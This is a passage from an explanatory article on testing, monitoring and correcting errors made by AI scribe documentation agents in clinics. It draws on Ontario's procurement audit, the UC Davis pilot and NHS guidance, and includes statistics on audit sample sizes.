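Once the clinician signs, other people and software can reuse an error without seeing the draft or the transcript. *AI Scribe Safety* (Sorin and Klang, 2026) describes how a signed note can feed into later notes, referrals, orders, billing codes and other AI tools. The article is a letter rather than a study, and Sorin and Klang call for research that follows errors from the visit through each later use.

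Suppose the clinician missed the husband's warfarin in a faulty draft and signed it as the patient's medicine. Three weeks later, a dentist postpones an extraction because a letter lists a blood thinner. Correcting the original note won't change the letter in the dentist's files. The clinic has to trace the error through everything that used it:

| Where the warfarin appears | What the clinic does |
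|---|---|
| Signed note | Adds a dated, signed correction and keeps the original readable |
| Medication list | Removes warfarin and records why |
| Clinical and billing codes | Removes codes based on the error and corrects any affected claim |
| Letter to the dentist | Sends a correction, and phones if treatment is due soon |
| Later notes and AI summaries | Corrects each one, or regenerates the summary from the corrected record |

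CMS expects any correction to be clearly and permanently marked, with its date and author identifiable. For Medicare payment this is good practice, and reviewers shouldn't deny a claim just because a correction falls short of it. In hospitals, the record system must also prevent anyone from altering an entry after authentication. The original has to remain available because another clinician may have acted on it. If a dentist postponed an extraction because of the original note, a later reader who sees only the corrected version won't understand why.

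Source tags can help the clinic find these copies, but not one that a clinician retyped or a sheet that the patient took home. The clinic should therefore also ask the patient who has received the information. The patient needs to know about the correction anyway, particularly if they might tell another clinician the wrong medicine or wonder whether they should be taking it.

Whoever receives the report should first pause the recording's scheduled deletion, because the audio can help show whether the software mislabelled the husband's words or the drafting model misattributed them despite a correct label. If the product is at fault, the clinic should tell the supplier and search other patients' notes for the same error.

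## Test before release and monitor in use

Tracing one wrong medicine through letters, codes and later notes takes far longer than finding the fault before anyone uses the product. Ontario had a chance to do that before April 2025, when it opened a list of approved documentation agents for health professionals to buy. Supply Ontario, the province's purchasing agency, tested each product on the same two simulated consultations, and medical professionals marked the notes. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026), published on 12 May, gives the results for the 20 products that Supply Ontario approved:

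| Problem in the notes | Products |
|---|---|
| A different drug from the one the doctor prescribed | 12 of 20 |
| Invented content, such as a referral for therapy or "no masses found" | 9 of 20 |
| Key mental health details missing from at least one note | 17 of 20 |
| Key mental health details missing from both notes | 6 of 20 |

Every approved product had at least one of these problems. They had little effect on approval because accuracy was worth 20 of the 530 points (4%), while a supplier's presence in Ontario was worth 159. A supplier needed 371 points overall, with no minimum in any category, so it could score zero for accuracy and still be approved.

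The test may also have made the products look better than they were. Suppliers generated the notes offline and signed a statement that they hadn't edited them. Without a live demonstration, Supply Ontario couldn't tell whether a supplier had run a recording several times and submitted the best note. The software also didn't have to make doctors attest that they had checked their notes, although guidelines advised doctors to check them.

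Stephen Crawford, the minister responsible for procurement, replied that the errors came from product testing rather than real-world use and that doctors make the final decisions, according to CP24's *Ontario AI used to take notes in medical appointments ‘hallucinated’ in testing* (2026). The test didn't show harm to any patient, but the province approved the products despite the results. Leaving the final decisions to doctors is a safeguard only if they catch the errors, and in Biro and colleagues' simulation, physicians missed most of the serious errors in AI drafts.

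The C.D. Howe Institute (2026), a Canadian think tank, considers the inaccuracies manageable if buyers are disciplined and people review the notes. Doctors who use scribes argue in Healthy Debate's *If AI scribes were the test run* that the most important finding was that Supply Ontario relied on suppliers' unverified claims. For example, 11 of the 20 suppliers submitted no independent security report or certification. Supply Ontario has agreed to set minimum scores and require results from bias testing, but it rejected the recommendation to give accuracy, security and bias more weight.

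Buyers in England shouldn't rely on NHS England's supplier registry to have done this work either. NHS England describes the registry as self-certified, checks only that suppliers have completed the requirements, and doesn't endorse the products listed.

### How much a clean test proves

Two consultations can reveal a common fault, but they are nearly useless for finding a rare one. If an agent makes a certain mistake in one note out of 20, two notes will reveal it only about 10% of the time. When a test finds no errors, this formula gives the highest error rate that is still plausible, at 95% confidence:

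(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Here *n* is the number of notes checked and *p* is the error rate. For more than about 30 notes, *p* is roughly 3 divided by *n*.

| Notes checked, with no errors found | Highest plausible error rate |
|---|---|
| 2 | 78% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

An agent that invents no allergies in 300 test notes may still invent them in use. If the true rate is just under 1%, a clinic that drafts 1,000 notes a week could get nearly ten invented allergies a week.

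### The pilot at UC Davis

Checking a few hundred notes is feasible if many clinicians share the work. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* describes a pilot at the University of California, Davis, in which 31 physicians used an agent for 7,545 notes in July and August 2024 and rated 356 of the drafts. On a short form, they recorded any of four types of error and rated the harm each type could cause if nobody corrected it, from 0 (negligible) to 5 (serious and imminent). Filling in the form took a median of 38 seconds, not counting the time to read the draft.

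| Error | Drafts | Share of 356 |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | 64 | 18.0% |
| Content that nobody discussed | 41 | 11.5% |
| Something from the visit that was inaccurate or attributed to the wrong person | 33 | 9.3% |
| Possible bias | 4 | 1.1% |
| Any error rated 4 or 5 | 19 | 5.3% |

One of the errors rated 4 was an instruction to start aspirin for ankle pain, which wasn't the plan. Another draft listed a spouse's anxiety medicine as the patient's. The physician rated that error only 2, but the same mistake with a blood thinner, such as the husband's warfarin in the invented call, could be much more dangerous.

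Nineteen serious errors in 356 drafts give a 95% interval of about 3.4% to 8.2% for the error rate. If that rate applied to all 7,545 drafts, about 260 to 620 of them had a potentially serious error before review. The uncertainty is greater than this interval suggests because drafts for the same physician tend to resemble each other. With a modest correlation of 0.05, the 356 drafts would provide about as much information as 234 independent ones, and the interval would be 3.1% to 9.0%.

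The physicians were volunteers, and most rated fewer than the 20 drafts requested. They judged drafts of their own visits from memory rather than a transcript, typically about four hours afterwards. They couldn't report an omission if they had forgotten the missing fact, so the true rate of omissions may well be higher. The severity scores depended on each physician's judgement.

The supplier also provided editing data for 960 notes, of which physicians left 14.9% unchanged. The average share of words changed ranged from 1.9% for one physician to 69.3% for another. This wide range is a reason to check some of the physicians' notes.

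### Write cases that set traps

Clinics should start with scripted consultations, because whoever writes the script knows what the note should contain and no patient is at risk. They don't have to write every script from scratch. *A comparative analysis of AI scribes* describes an Australian study that took its four consultations from a case bank for GP examinations. A clinic can adapt cases like these by adding traps for known types of error:

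| Trap in the script | The draft fails if it... |
|---|---|
| The patient's answer about allergies is inaudible | Gives any answer |
| A relative mentions their own medicine | Adds it to the patient's medicines |
| The clinician names one drug, then switches to another | Starts the first drug |
| The clinician prescribes a drug with a sound-alike name | Lists the other drug |
| The clinician wants a test "if they can fit you in" | Records the test as done |
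| The consultation is by telephone | Includes an examination finding |
| The patient mentions low mood once, while leaving | Leaves it out |
| The clinician gives a diagnosis and says they aren't sure | Omits the diagnosis or the doubt |

Some cases should have no traps, so that the clinic also learns how the agent handles an ordinary visit. The set should also match the clinic's own specialties and patients. If a fifth of visits involve an interpreter, about a fifth of the cases should too. The Veterans Health Administration's test had only five scripts, but two included non-English accents, one had background noise and one had speech through a mask, according to Federal Practitioner.

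Results for a small group need the same caution as results for a rare error. If 30 notes for patients with a particular accent contain no serious errors, the rate of serious errors for that group could still be as high as 10%. A clinic that can't collect enough cases for a group can still use the agent with those patients, but it should review more of their notes after release.

Clinic staff, not the supplier, should run the tests in the clinic's own rooms with its own microphones. They should run each recording several times and keep every draft, because the same audio can produce a correct note on one run and a wrong one on the next. They also need recordings of different consultations, because ten drafts from one recording give much less information about the agent's overall error rate than one draft from each of ten recordings.

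The contract should allow the clinic to share its results. Contractual limits prevented the veterans' study from interpreting results for specific vendors, and the Australian researchers withheld product names because of commercial sensitivities, so buyers can't use either study to choose between products.

### Set the standard and the stop rules first

Fox and colleagues found that the error rate depends heavily on the review instructions, so reviewers need a written definition of an error before they see any notes. The definition should specify which omissions count and give examples for each level of severity, as the UC Davis researchers did. Two clinicians can then rate the same 20 or 30 notes separately, compare their ratings and rewrite any rule they understood differently.

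The clinic should also decide in advance what would make it stop. After months of work on a rollout, people can easily find reasons to dismiss a bad result. These rules would be a reasonable start:

| Event | Response |
|---|---|
| A draft goes into the wrong patient's record | Stop all use until the clinic finds the cause |
| The agent signs, sends or orders something by itself | Stop all use and remove its access to the record |
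| A scripted case repeatedly produces a wrong drug or an invented allergy | Don't release the agent until the supplier fixes the fault or a check reliably catches it |
| Five or more of 100 randomly chosen drafts contain a serious error | Add no new users, and investigate |

The number in the last rule is a compromise. With 100 drafts, chance has a large effect on the count:

| True rate of serious errors | Chance of finding five or more in 100 drafts |
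|---|---|
| 2% | 5% |
| 5% | 56% |
| 8% | 91% |

The rule would rarely interrupt a rollout at a rate of 2% and would usually do so at 8%. At 5%, close to the rate at UC Davis, it would do so about half the time. To distinguish 5% from 2% reliably, a clinic has to check several hundred drafts. It may also choose a stricter limit, particularly if its clinicians have little time for review.

Other researchers set limits like this before they start. *Assessing the potential utility of large language models*, the protocol for a study of community health workers in Rwanda, requires independent researchers to check machine transcripts against a random 20% of the recordings. The team must act if errors reach 15%.

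### Release the agent in stages

NHS England tells organisations to appoint a clinical safety officer and keep a hazard log, a list of what could go wrong and what the organisation is doing about it. For a documentation agent, the log could start with the traps in the scripted cases. Pilots may last up to four months and must meet the same requirements as full use.

Four months is long enough to check 300 drafts. Reading a 400-word draft and its 1,500-word transcript takes about eight minutes at an ordinary reading speed, so 300 would take 40 hours, or about two and a half hours a week. That is a lot of time for a small practice, which could share the work with neighbouring practices that use the same product and settings.

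Kaiser Permanente's *Quality assurance informs large-scale use of ambient AI clinical documentation* describes a 10-week pilot that the organisation ran in early 2024 before releasing its agent across eight regions. Britain's national commission on AI in healthcare also recommends a staged rollout of new tools, according to MLex's *AI in UK healthcare needs slow rollout and close monitoring, report says* (2026).

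### Check a random sample after release

Once the agent is in routine use, software should choose the notes for audit at random, because clinicians who pick their own may choose short visits or notes they remember as good. Reviewers compare the draft and the signed note with the transcript. If they find ten serious errors in the drafts and four of those remain in the signed notes, the clinicians missed 40%, though so few errors give only a rough estimate. The clinic has to draw the sample before it deletes the recordings. Reviewers should listen to the audio for doses, allergies and other high-risk items, because the transcript may also be wrong.

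NHS England says organisations should collect and analyse their monitoring data independently of the manufacturer. To do so, they need transcripts they can open. *Using ambient AI in clinical consultations* notes that no common standard governs how commercial scribes handle audio and transcripts, and calls for suppliers to provide timestamps, speaker labels and error rates. A clinic should require these in its contract.

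Small samples can easily miss a new problem. If a clinic checks 20 notes a month, an error that affects 5% of notes has a 36% chance of not appearing in that month's sample. An LLM judge can read every note, but it may consistently miss one kind of harm. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) therefore recommends that clinicians review outputs the judge accepted as well as those it rejected.

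Transcripts also omit anything nobody said aloud, such as a clinician's observation that the patient was limping. *Beyond Time Saved* proposes that clinicians write or dictate a brief note of their own for one encounter in 20, before they see the draft. For a clinician with 20 patients a day, that is one extra note. Comparing these notes with the drafts can show which details the drafts regularly lack, including social and psychological ones, but a clinician who does this once a day is unlikely to catch a rare mistake.

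### Retest after every update

A supplier can change the model or its instructions at any time, so the contract should require notice of updates and, if possible, let the clinic return to the previous version.

The developers of Hyperscribe tested each new version before release, according to *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians*. They ran each of seven versions on 823 cases, generating five notes per case with OpenAI's models and five with Anthropic's, for a total of 8,230 notes per version. A clinic can't test at this scale by hand, but it can keep its scripted recordings and run them through the old and new versions.

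Testing the old and new versions on the same recordings makes it easier to see what the update changed, because live notes from before and after the update come from different visits. To have an 80% chance of detecting that the rate of serious errors had doubled from 5% to 10%, a clinic would need to check about 435 notes from before the update and 435 from after it.

A fixed set of test cases covers only problems somebody has already thought of. A supplier that knows the cases may also tune the product to pass them. The clinic should keep some cases private and regularly add new ones, including every serious error it finds in use. If an LLM judge scores the notes, the clinic should also rerun the judge on notes that clinicians have already labelled, since an update to the judge can make an unchanged agent look better or worse.

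Automatic monitoring can also help detect unannounced changes. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (2026) describes a method that places notional bets that incoming text has changed and raises an alarm when it wins enough of them. The researchers applied it to scribe drafts and clinicians' edits in a rheumatology department at the University of California, San Francisco, from 60 days before a known model update to 60 days after. Edits that restructured notes or removed unnecessary text became less common after the update. The new drafts were more concise, and many rheumatologists said the update had improved them, but a drop in edits can also mean that clinicians are paying less attention. An alarm is therefore a reason for the clinic to read the notes, because the change may be good or bad.

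### Make errors easy to report

Few people report scribe errors through official channels. HSJ (2026), a health service journal, found that the MHRA's Yellow Card scheme for reporting safety problems received five reports about these products in the 12 months to early May. When HSJ looked up the 23 suppliers then on NHS England's registry, the reporting website recognised only three. The MHRA added the other 20 after HSJ asked about them.

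The five reports must be far fewer than the actual errors. In *Ambient AI in Primary Care*, a survey of UK GPs in August 2025, 45 of the 141 who used a scribe said errors occurred often or always. Most of the errors were minor, and 55% of users considered the scribe's notes better than standard ones, which may partly explain why so few people file a report.

NHS England directs staff to report safety concerns through their local incident system, which feeds a national database, and to use Yellow Card as well if the product is a medical device. A report button on the review screen could attach the draft, the transcript and the software version, so that the clinician only has to mark the error. Clinicians can't report errors they don't notice, and the number of reports may rise after a training session even if the agent hasn't changed. A clinic therefore shouldn't treat a low number as evidence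 of safety or punish a team for a high one.

*The use of Ambient Voice Technology in hospitals*, from England's health safety investigator HSSIB, also refers to signs that the routes for recognising and reporting AI incidents are too immature to give confidence that anyone is identifying new risks. HSSIB's investigation will examine how these products have harmed or could harm patients, and who is accountable for their safety. It expects to publish its report in summer 2027.

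### Let patients correct the note

Patients sometimes catch what everyone else has missed. Healthwatch England's *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?* (2026), published in July, includes a patient who found a wrong diagnosis in a summary. The patient was also a healthcare professional, and the clinic eventually corrected it. The Next Web's *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* describes more of the watchdog's cases from press coverage at the end of August:

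- A test result of "null demyelination" became "demyelination", a type of nerve damage that occurs in multiple sclerosis.
- A summary left out a consultant's instruction to get a repeat prescription for migraine medicine.
- A note recorded advice to continue Prozac, which the doctor had neither prescribed nor discussed.

Healthwatch England collected 44 stories from people who chose to respond, so the stories can't be used to estimate an error rate. One person said a clinic letter was more accurate than some earlier ones, and Healthwatch England says it is unclear whether scribes cause more or fewer inaccuracies than clinicians writing their own notes.

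A clinic can make patients' corrections more useful by sending them the note while the recording still exists, with a simple way to dispute a line. Healthwatch England recommends telling patients whom to contact about errors. Patients are well placed to check their own medicines, allergies and history, but they may not recognise a wrong laboratory value, and many will never open the note. Others may have trouble getting a correction. One person with a communication disability told Healthwatch England that the AI-generated notes didn't match what they had meant to say, and that GPs were unwilling to meet their communication needs or didn't even know about them.

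The watchdog also commissioned a YouGov poll of 4,039 adults in April. In it, 48% said they would be comfortable with a scribe at a routine health check, but only 28% said so for a conversation about mental health and 23% for one about domestic abuse. Some patients may therefore leave out the most important part of their story when they know they are being recorded. The note would still match the transcript, so auditing them would not detect the omission. NHS England advises organisations to monitor whether any patient groups hesitate to seek care because of scribes. A clinic could also compare how often patients raise sensitive subjects with and without the agent, but the comparison would be rough because patients who refuse recording may differ from those who accept it.
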